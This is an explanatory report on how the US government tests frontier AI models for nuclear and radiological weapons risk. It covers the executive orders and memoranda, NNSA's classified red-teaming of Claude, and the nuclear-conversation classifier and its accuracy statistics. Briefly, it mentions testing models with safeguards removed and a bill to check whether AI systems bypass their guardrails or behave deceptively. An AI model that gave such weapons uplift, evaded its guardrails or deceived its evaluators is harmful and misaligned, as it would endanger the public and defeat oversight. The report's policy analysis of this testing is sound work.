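# How the US government treats AI help with nuclear and radiological weapons as a security concern

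## Why does the government treat AI help with nuclear weapons as a security concern?

Since 2023 the United States government has treated the possibility that an AI model could help someone build or use a nuclear or radiological weapon as a national security matter. The Department of Energy (DOE) leads the testing of models for this risk, chiefly through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. President Biden gave the first formal orders on 30 October 2023, in *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The policy concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models near the most capable of their time. Officials usually discuss this risk together with those from other chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

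Grouping chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one heading makes policy easier to draft, but each kind requires different materials, skills and buildings. An AI model that helps someone get closer to one kind of weapon may not help with another. Much of the disagreement over the nuclear part of the policy is about which obstacles a model could remove.

### Uplift, and what each weapon demands

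Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model, compared with what they could do using other available sources. A model gives no uplift by reciting a physics textbook to someone who owns it, but it may give some by finding an error in that person's calculation. A high score on a nuclear physics quiz is therefore weak evidence of uplift, because uplift depends on who is asking, what other sources they have and which step they are stuck on.

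A nuclear weapon draws its energy from fission or fusion and needs special material such as highly enriched uranium or plutonium. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a February 2025 model, described this material and the plants that enrich or reprocess it as tightly controlled, expensive and difficult to conceal. Building a weapon also takes skilled people. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) says that scarce material and visible plants kept the odds of an undetected bomb program low for most of the years since the Cold War. It then raises the possibility that language models could soon replace the experts who design a bomb and hide the work. This concern applies to governments at least as much as to terrorists, since a state may already have uranium and buildings but too few experienced staff. Specialists disagree over whether material or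 knowledge is the main obstacle.

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The best-known form is the dirty bomb, which Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) describes as conventional explosives combined with radioactive material. Building one doesn't require fissile material, an enrichment plant or knowledge of chain-reaction physics. Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources, so the material is not confined to state programs. A radiological weapon is therefore physically easier to build than a nuclear weapon, though it does far less harm. Because the two differ this much, testing whether an AI model can help with one gives poor evidence about whether it can help with the other.

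### Restricted Data

US law treats nuclear weapon information differently from other secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry, this category covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or removed from the category.

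Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whereas ordinary secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that it applies even to something a Princeton undergraduate works out alone. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code allows the responsible officials to declassify such information for publication once they determine that this would pose no undue risk to the common defense and security. DOE inherited much of that role from the old Atomic Energy Commission. For data that relate mainly to the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must also agree to publication, and the president settles any dispute. Officials can also remove some data from the category without making them public, if the ordinary rules for defense secrets would protect them well enough. DOE's access rule, as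 it stood in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), required both a security clearance and a need to know, and it applied to anyone who might generate Restricted Data as well as to those who already had it.

These restrictions make it hard for AI companies to test what their models know about nuclear weapons. Testers ask a model hard questions and check its answers against an answer key. For the decisive steps in making a nuclear weapon, that key is Restricted Data. Testers who lack it cannot tell a correct answer from a fluent mistake, and DOE cannot lawfully give it to a company's uncleared staff. A company that put together a good enough key of its own might create Restricted Data in its own offices.

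OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that these risks are hard to evaluate fully without the government. OpenAI assessed GPT-4.5 without using classified information or Restricted Data. It judged that the model could not meaningfully assist in developing nuclear or radiological weapons, but added that this judgment was limited by what it could test and that a comprehensive evaluation would require DOE. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has called the evaluation of nuclear risk "challenging for a private company acting alone". When NNSA later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs to look for in nuclear conversations, it had to write the list at a classification level that the company could receive.

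DOE therefore leads for legal reasons as well as for its expertise. The drawback is that the people best able to judge a model's answers face the tightest restrictions on publishing what they find.

### Helping a weapon-maker and giving away a secret

Official statements often combine two concerns that require different evidence. One is that a model will make it easier for someone to build a weapon. The other is that it will disclose secret information or reconstruct it from public material.

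Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic was working with NNSA to ensure that its models did not help people make weapons and to check that they did not share potentially dangerous nuclear information. Wendin Smith, then the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, spoke of a "national security imperative" to test whether AI could "generate outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks". Such an output might be practical advice to a terrorist or a classified figure that no terrorist could use.

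A model could breach secrecy with almost no uplift by stating a real weapon secret to someone who will never have plutonium. It could also provide uplift without revealing any secret, by coaching someone through a long series of tasks using only open literature. Radiological weapons belong mostly to the second case, because Restricted Data covers atomic weapons and special nuclear material, and a dirty bomb requires neither. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not, while detecting a disclosure requires a cleared expert to read the output.

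Reconstructing weapon designs from public information was a legal problem long before language models existed. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. Three years later the writer Howard Morland used interviews and public sources to piece together an account of the hydrogen bomb for the magazine *The Progressive*. The government sued to stop publication. Its lawyers conceded that the science was public but argued that the danger was in setting out "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge granted a preliminary injunction.

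Zhang and Henderson see an obvious parallel with models that combine scattered public facts on request. They think a court is highly likely to treat such an output as an unlawful communication of Restricted Data, even if every fact in it was public. They say that if a company keeps the model on its own servers and can filter the answers, perhaps only the outputs could be born secret. If the company publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download and run, the weights themselves might be born secret, and nobody could recall them.

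Zhang and Henderson's reading of the statute is plausible, but a prosecutor could not count on a court accepting it. *The Progressive*'s case is the only one to have tested born secrecy against the First Amendment, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), and it ended without an appeal ruling when the government dropped it after a newspaper printed similar material. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. To block publication in advance, the government must show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and no clear precedent exists for meeting that standard with a speculative risk.

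### Executive Order 14110

The order takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register, and few of its lines concern nuclear weapons. The word "nuclear" appears only once in section 4, which covers safety and security.

It first appears earlier, in section 3(k), which defines a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, generally without human labeling, and can be used in many contexts. It also performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The section's three examples are making it much easier for non-experts to design, produce, obtain or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model qualifies even if it has safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

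The CBRN example is in effect a test of uplift, though it doesn't use that word, and it concerns help given to amateurs. A model that saved a government's weapon scientists two years of work would not fit the example, but it could still fall under the general wording about serious risks to security.

In Section 4.1(b), the most relevant clause, Biden gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until late July 2024, to develop a plan for AI evaluation tools and testbeds, and to carry it out as far as law and funds allowed. At the least, DOE had to build tools for checking whether a model's answers could pose a danger in any of six areas: nuclear matters, nonproliferation, biology, chemistry, critical infrastructure and energy security. The tools also had to assess near-term extrapolations of AI capabilities, so that they would not quickly become obsolete. DOE was to do the work "solely for the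 purposes of guarding against these threats", and to develop guardrails that reduced the risks. The likely reason for "solely" is that a good test of weapon knowledge contains such knowledge, so the tools could also help someone design a bomb. The clause did not require companies to submit their models.

In section 4.2, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to have the Commerce Department require reports from firms developing potential dual-use foundation models. The firms had to describe their training plans, how they protected model weights, and their results in red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output or reveal flaws. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, firms had to include the results of any tests they had run on four dangers, which did not include nuclear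 or radiological weapons. The four were biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

Nobody can know whether a model meets the definition in 3(k) before testing it, so the reporting rule used a rougher criterion, the amount of computation used in training. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or arithmetic steps. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. There was no lower threshold for models trained on nuclear engineering or weapons physics. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if their cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform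 10^26 operations.

Section 4.4 is the only part with CBRN in its title, and its opening sentence includes the qualifier "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate, in consultation with DOE and the White House science office, how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats, and to report to the president. The rest of the section is about biology and covers a National Academies study of biosecurity and a scheme for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA.

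Section 4.7 required agencies to review their public data for CBRN risks, including the risk that a dataset harmless on its own becomes dangerous when combined with others. This applied the reasoning of *The Progressive*'s case to government datasets. Section 4.8 led to the memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024, which contained much fuller nuclear instructions. President Trump revoked the order itself in January 2025.

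### The 2024 Homeland Security report

The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced the study ordered in section 4.4. It ran to 24 pages, MeriTalk reported, and the office finished it in late April 2024 but did not release it until 21 June. Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary in charge, said on a Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that her staff talked to every major developer of large language models, allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics, then repeatedly took the findings to other agencies. Surveying informed opinion in this way is sensible for an early policy paper, but it does not test uplift experimentally.

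The study's main finding was that AI would lower barriers to entry. The department wrote that wider access to AI "may create novel risks to the homeland", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). But Callahan told the podcast that AI had not yet made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat, and that she was less worried after the study than before it. The study also found that some existing chemical and biological models had high failure rates and produced confabulations, as Axios' *DHS* (2024) noted. The office wanted standards in place before the predicted risks emerged.

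The DHS report also found gaps in oversight. Limits in existing biological and chemical security rules, combined with AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), and "cloud labs" could let people make components remotely. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* listed nonbinding proposals to keep sensitive chemical and biological data out of public databases that AI could train on, set thresholds for unacceptably dangerous answers, and agree on guidance across agencies about what to classify.

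The report contained much less about nuclear and radiological weapons. Callahan explained why in an interview with Nover, in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*. She said that AI-driven innovation was further along in chemistry and biology, that some models had already absorbed chemical and biological formulas, and that DOE was preparing a separate classified report on radiological and nuclear weapons. She did not rank the nuclear danger as smaller, describing all such weapons as low probability and high impact, and added that physically making them remained hard.

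DHS and DOE also took different approaches. Callahan's office recommended that the government give developers unclassified benchmarks and guidelines for their own red-teaming instead of red-teaming private models itself. This suits a field where officials can write useful guidance without revealing secrets. In April 2024, the month DHS finished its report, staff at DOE's NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet themselves.

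## What was the nuclear agency told to test, and what is known of the results?

NNSA began red-teaming Claude before DOE and the Commerce Department formally agreed, in the summer of 2024, who would test AI models for which dangers. Under the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with Commerce, DOE leads both unclassified tests and classified evaluations of models for nuclear and radiological threats. Classified evaluations use secret information or run on secure government systems. Commerce leads unclassified tests for other dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. It also negotiates with companies for access to their models for both departments' tests.

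The five-year agreement is not legally binding, provides no money and lets either department leave with 30 days' notice. DOE promised to brief Commerce staff on classified conclusions only if they have clearances and a need to know, so the officials who negotiate with a company may not know what worried NNSA about its model.

President Biden confirmed most of this split on 24 October 2024 in his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). He made the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's main contact for AI developers. AISI was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and models that act autonomously. Biden excluded nuclear risk, "the assessment of which shall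 be led by DOE". He assigned classified testing for cyberattacks to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency.

Agencies had to send their test results to AISI within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If any agency decided that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI would normally tell the developer. Biden's orders bound only the agencies, so companies could decline to hand over a model.

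Biden went further on testing AI for nuclear risks than for chemical and biological ones. For chemical and biological weapons, he asked for a pilot project at DOE and a roadmap toward classified evaluations. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. That worry is probably smaller for nuclear tests of AI, since the United States openly maintains a nuclear arsenal but has renounced biological and chemical weapons.

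NSM-25 came with a separate framework on the government's own use of AI. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reported that the framework forbids removing humans from the decisions that inform and carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons. NNSA's testing is unrelated to that rule and concerns only what models could tell other people or do for them.

On 20 November 2024 AISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to coordinate the agencies. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ten of DOE's 17 national laboratories among the first members, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three that design US nuclear weapons. The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health also joined. Members were to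 develop new tests together and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, on subjects including radiological and nuclear security. The taskforce continued after the change of president. The institute reported participants from more than ten agencies in a May 2026 update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, but it gave no findings.

### What NNSA had to build

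In section 3.3(f)(iii) of NSM-25, Biden told DOE, acting mainly through NNSA, to "seek to develop" the ability to test quickly and systematically whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. This wording is softer than in the previous paragraph, where he told the NSA to "develop" its cyber tests.

NNSA first needed somewhere to run the tests. Biden asked for infrastructure that could run both classified and unclassified tests and could use Restricted Data and classified information about threats. Cleared experts could then check a model's answers there against information that companies lack.

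NNSA also had to create and regularly update automated evaluations, in which a computer asks a model a set of questions and marks the answers. Automated tests are easy to repeat on each new model, but they can't follow up on a half-useful answer as a determined person would. Biden therefore also asked for an interface through which human experts could do the red-teaming.

Biden ordered "technical and legal tooling" to transfer models to these facilities rapidly and securely. He named the government's own models, open-weight models (which anyone can download), and companies' proprietary models. Transfers of proprietary models are the hardest to arrange, because the weights are valuable trade secrets and because NNSA could not return a copy to the company after training it on secret material.

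DOE had to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model's "radiological and nuclear knowledge, capabilities, and implications" within 30 days of the model becoming available to NNSA at a suitable classification level. A company could therefore release a model to the public months before NNSA received it, or never supply it to NNSA, without DOE missing the deadline.

DOE had to test models without significant modifications and, "as appropriate", after fine-tuning or other changes that might improve their performance. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Testing the unmodified model shows roughly what an ordinary user would get, including any refusals. Testing a fine-tuned version better shows what the model could do for someone who had removed its refusals or taught it specialist material. The difference matters most for open-weight models, since the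 developer cannot stop anyone from modifying a downloaded copy.

Finally, DOE had to send the president an assessment at least once a year, through the national security adviser. It had three required parts:

- a concise summary of the findings of each nuclear and radiological evaluation from the previous 12 months;
- a recommendation on whether any problem needed correcting, including steps to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data and other secrets;
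- a statement on whether the scientific tools and methods behind the tests were adequate.

The last part could be the most useful to outsiders, because a reassuring result means little if the test was weak. But Biden did not require DOE to publish any of the assessment.

### The deadlines, and the evidence that DOE met them

Biden set the deadlines in days from 24 October 2024.

| Days allowed | Date due | Task |
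|---|---|---|
| 120 | 21 February 2025 | Seek to develop the testing capability |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | Use it to complete initial evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | Send the president the first yearly assessment |

President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, 88 days into the count, so all three dates fell under his administration. The orders stayed in force until he rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026. The second yearly assessment would have been due by July 2026.

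The best public evidence suggests that NNSA had not finished the work due by the first deadline. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems, began a $28.4 million investment in NNSA in December 2025, nearly ten months after the due date. According to the fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, NNSA's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". Biden had asked for rapid testing. However, an agency seeking money has a reason to describe its equipment as poor, and NNSA could run some tests by then, since it had been testing Claude for over a year. Only part of the money is for AI testing, as it also covers wildfire tracking and a tool for assessing radiological emergencies.

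NNSA's budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, also suggests that the agency was still working toward the task Biden had set. The request, in the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, makes it a priority to keep experts who can enable "timely evaluations" of the nuclear and radiological "knowledge, capabilities, and implications" of frontier models. The second quoted phrase comes almost word for word from NSM-25. The request names the Nuclear Threat Science subprogram as NNSA's lead on how AI is changing the threat from weapons of mass destruction. The subprogram's staff also study how AI tools, combined with openly available computer codes, could strengthen an adversary. NNSA asked for an extra $152 million for the wider counterterrorism program, which also pays for emergency equipment, training and nuclear forensics. The request gives no test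 results.

NNSA evaluated at least some models, but no public record gives both the date it received a model and the date it finished the initial evaluation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it met the second deadline, which was 30 days.

There is no public evidence of whether DOE delivered the yearly assessment. None would be expected either way, because the assessment would have gone to the White House and probably contained classified findings.

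In July 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, introduced a bill to give such testing a basis in law. The U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026) would direct NNSA to establish an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program". The program would use the national laboratories to check whether advanced systems generate sensitive nuclear information, bypass their guardrails or behave deceptively, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). The sponsors presumably thought the existing arrangements were not enough, though they may simply have wanted to make them permanent.

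### NNSA's work with Anthropic

Most of what the public knows about the tests comes from Anthropic. NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet first and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot program that was to run through February 2025. The tests took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic told Axios it believed no frontier model had run in one before. Amazon Web Services helped prepare Claude for government use. According to *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a digest of a WIRED article, DOE already had top secret Amazon servers when the work began, and NNSA red-teamed successive Claude models on them.

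Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found, citing the sensitivity of the work. It told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. Even a full account would be of limited use now, because several newer generations of Claude have replaced the models NNSA tested.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) opens with risk ratings for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical weapons, and for an AI's ability to improve itself, but none of them covers nuclear weapons. The lack of a nuclear rating doesn't show whether NNSA tested GPT-5.6, since a company could take part in classified tests without being free to describe them.

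### The nuclear classifier

The most detailed public result concerns a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, having developed it with NNSA and DOE laboratories. It separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Its accuracy does not measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon, because a classifier could catch every dangerous question put to a model that had no useful answers.

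After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic its list of warning signs, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. Using artificial prompts meant Anthropic did not have to show users' conversations to the government, and NNSA did not have to reveal classified information.

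Anthropic reported that in preliminary testing the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. The company did not say how many prompts of each kind it used, but these rates imply that roughly 73 percent were nuclear weapons prompts and 27 percent were harmless. Since the classifier flagged no harmless prompts, all its errors were missed nuclear weapons prompts. These misses made up 3.8 percent of all prompts and 5.2 percent of the nuclear weapons prompts, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73.

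An Anthropic spokesperson put the total at more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If the published rates come from a set of about that size, the classifier missed around 11 of some 220 worrying prompts, and the finding of no false alarms is based on only about 80 harmless ones.

### Illustration: what 80 harmless prompts can show

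Suppose that each harmless prompt has the same probability *p* of setting off a false alarm, independently of the others. The probability that *n* harmless prompts all pass is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest false-alarm rate that a perfect score still allows at 95 percent confidence, set that probability to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 80 prompts, the limit is 3/80, or 3.75 percent. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 27.

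A rate like that matters mainly when dangerous conversations are uncommon, and Anthropic calls nuclear conversations rare. In a hypothetical set of one million conversations on nuclear subjects, 100 of them dangerous, a classifier with a 94.8 percent detection rate would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag at each rate, and how many harmless prompts it would have to pass without error to establish that rate.

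| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are genuine | Harmless test prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | about 37,500 | 0.25% | 80 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% | 30,000 |

In the first row, reviewers would read about 400 flagged conversations for each dangerous one. The calculation also generously assumes that the test prompts resemble real conversations. Anthropic acknowledged that its artificial prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, while real traffic was "more complex and surprising".

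The classifier did produce false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real Claude traffic. Events in the Middle East had people asking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these by having another tool review flagged conversations in groups, which gives it more context. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in practice, but did not say how many conversations it flagged or how many of those came from real users seeking help with a weapon.

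## What has the Trump administration kept, dropped and changed?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, but left NSM-25 in force for another sixteen months. NSM-25 mattered more than the order for testing AI models' nuclear risks, and DOE's deadline under the order had already passed. The bigger loss was the reporting rule, the only part of Biden's policy that bound AI companies as well as federal agencies, though it had not yet required companies to report the results of tests for nuclear risks.

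### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but he kept the testing work. CAISI would remain the industry's main contact in government, sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would also assess foreign AI systems, including any hidden malicious behavior.

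Lutnick said that CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and did not mention nuclear or radiological weapons. This omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, because Biden had given AISI nearly the same list and reserved nuclear risk for DOE. Biden's list also included models that act autonomously. Lutnick named DOE among the agencies that would help CAISI develop and run evaluations, but did not repeat that DOE leads on nuclear risk.

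The word "demonstrable" suggests that the administration prioritizes dangers that tests can already show. Nobody outside the government can judge whether nuclear risk meets that standard, because DOE's test results are secret.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The text, archived as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, mentions nuclear weapons once. Near the end, the White House warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons. Elsewhere in the plan, "nuclear" refers only to sources of electricity.

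The White House recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems for these risks, in partnership with developers and with agencies that have "relevant expertise in CBRNE and cyber risks". DOE has most of that expertise for nuclear weapons, though the recommendation does not name it. A separate item lists DOE among the agencies that should recruit leading AI researchers so that the government can keep offering up-to-date evaluations.

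The plan's wording put CAISI in charge of nuclear evaluations, which NSM-25 had assigned to DOE. But the plan is a list of "Recommended Policy Actions", and this one has no deadline or budget, so the plan could not overrule NSM-25, a presidential directive that was still in force. The White House probably meant CAISI to coordinate the work while DOE ran the nuclear tests, as the two departments had agreed in 2024.

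The White House also justified testing on strategic grounds, arguing in the plan that because American companies lead in AI, the risks in their models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". On this reasoning, a nuclear evaluation of an American model is useful even if the company's safeguards work perfectly, because a foreign developer may soon build an equally capable model without them.

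Under a separate biosecurity heading, the White House recommended that institutions with federal research funding use only DNA synthesis providers that screen orders and verify customers, and that the government enforce this instead of relying on voluntary promises. It proposed nothing similar for nuclear or radiological materials. One likely reason is that governments already control plutonium and highly enriched uranium closely, while a laboratory can order synthetic DNA from a commercial supplier.

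The White House also recommended encouraging open-weight models, which could make nuclear risks harder to contain. It wrote that the choice to release one is "fundamentally up to the developer", and made no exception for a model that did badly in a nuclear evaluation. If DOE found a serious problem before release, officials would have to persuade the company to hold the model back or rely on the Atomic Energy Act, whose reach is largely untested.

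### A limit on NNSA's AI money

Congress restricted NNSA's AI spending in section 3117 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. NNSA may use its money for AI research, AI programs and the associated computing hardware only to support its "nuclear security missions", according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*. The limit applies to fiscal 2026 "or any subsequent fiscal year" and now appears in the U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*.

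Section 3117 does not define "nuclear security missions". Testing whether a commercial model could help someone build a nuclear weapon almost certainly qualifies, since NNSA's work includes preventing proliferation and nuclear terrorism. Tests for radiological weapons should qualify for the same reason, although someone reading "nuclear" narrowly could object. Using the same money to test a model for biological or cyber risks would be much harder to justify, even if an NNSA laboratory had the right experts.

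Congress did leave a way to use those experts. NNSA's laboratories may support another agency's national security AI program if that agency pays the full cost, including infrastructure and utilities, and the work does not interfere with the laboratory's nuclear mission. If CAISI wanted scientists at Los Alamos to test a model for biological risks, the Commerce Department would normally have to pay for it, and its 2024 agreement with DOE provides no money. The exception covers only agencies outside DOE. Other DOE offices may set up their own national security AI programs, but the section does not give them the same access to NNSA's resources.

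The restriction probably helps nuclear testing by keeping NNSA's AI money away from unrelated projects. It also makes it harder to arrange a single test of a model for all CBRN risks.

### The May 2026 agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The government already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that these had not covered every frontier developer. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions.

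NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes several terms that would be useful for nuclear tests. The agreements support testing in classified environments, which NNSA needs. Under the 2024 agreement, Commerce negotiates access to models for DOE as well as itself, so the new terms could benefit both departments. Evaluators from across the government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

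Developers also often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which would serve one purpose of the modified-model tests in NSM-25.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some on unreleased models. It did not say what they covered, and the announcement does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons. The agreements therefore show that the three companies were willing to support classified testing, but not that any of them had given a model to NNSA.

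### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a "classified benchmarking process" that covers only "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". It doesn't mention nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons.

Under the order, officials first develop the benchmarks and set a threshold of cyber ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models exceed it and are therefore "covered frontier models". A developer may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory license or approval for new models.

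A model could therefore be very good at weapons physics and still fall outside the scheme if it was poor at hacking. This may be rare among general-purpose models, which tend to improve in many subjects at once. Under the order, early access isn't limited to cyber testing, so DOE might be able to use it for nuclear tests. But Trump gave DOE no task in the order and did not name it among the agencies designing the scheme.

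The administration finished the voluntary framework in August. The framework was still unreleased on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials added nuclear testing to the framework.

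The administration has treated cyber risk as more urgent in practice too. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. There is no public case of the government doing the same because of a nuclear evaluation.

### NSPM-11

Three days later, on 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The memorandum "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance" (section 3(f)), which ended Biden's orders to test AI for nuclear risks.

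The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mainly about how the government should buy, use and protect AI. Trump told agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, use several suppliers and make sure no company could disable a system the military depends on. The public text does not include the word "nuclear".

NSPM-11 gives DOE several tasks, but they serve other purposes. The table compares Biden's main orders on testing AI for nuclear risks with the closest provisions in NSPM-11.

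| Biden's order in NSM-25 | Closest provision in the public text of NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Build facilities that can test models using Restricted Data | Plan secure computing facilities and an "AI test range" for national security uses |
| Have experts red-team models for nuclear and radiological risks | Form partnerships to protect companies' AI technology, which may include joint red-teaming |
| Complete an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model | None |
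| Send the president a yearly assessment of nuclear and radiological findings | None |

DOE could use some of these provisions to test AI models for nuclear risks. For example, a secure test range might run evaluations, and a company that joined a security partnership might agree to one. But the partnerships are meant to stop outsiders from stealing or copying American models, including through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. A model that is secure against theft could still give dangerous help to its ordinary users.

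Trump also told DOE to develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for using AI in science. In July 2026 the White House announced plans to invest $5 billion in the program across many agencies, including DOE and NNSA, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). Section 3117 lets NNSA spend its own AI money only on the parts of this work that support its nuclear security missions.

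The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 says Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, burdened the government's adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single vendors. None of the reasons it gives for rescinding the memorandum concerns nuclear testing. The White House may have dropped the nuclear orders only because they were part of a document it disliked for other reasons.

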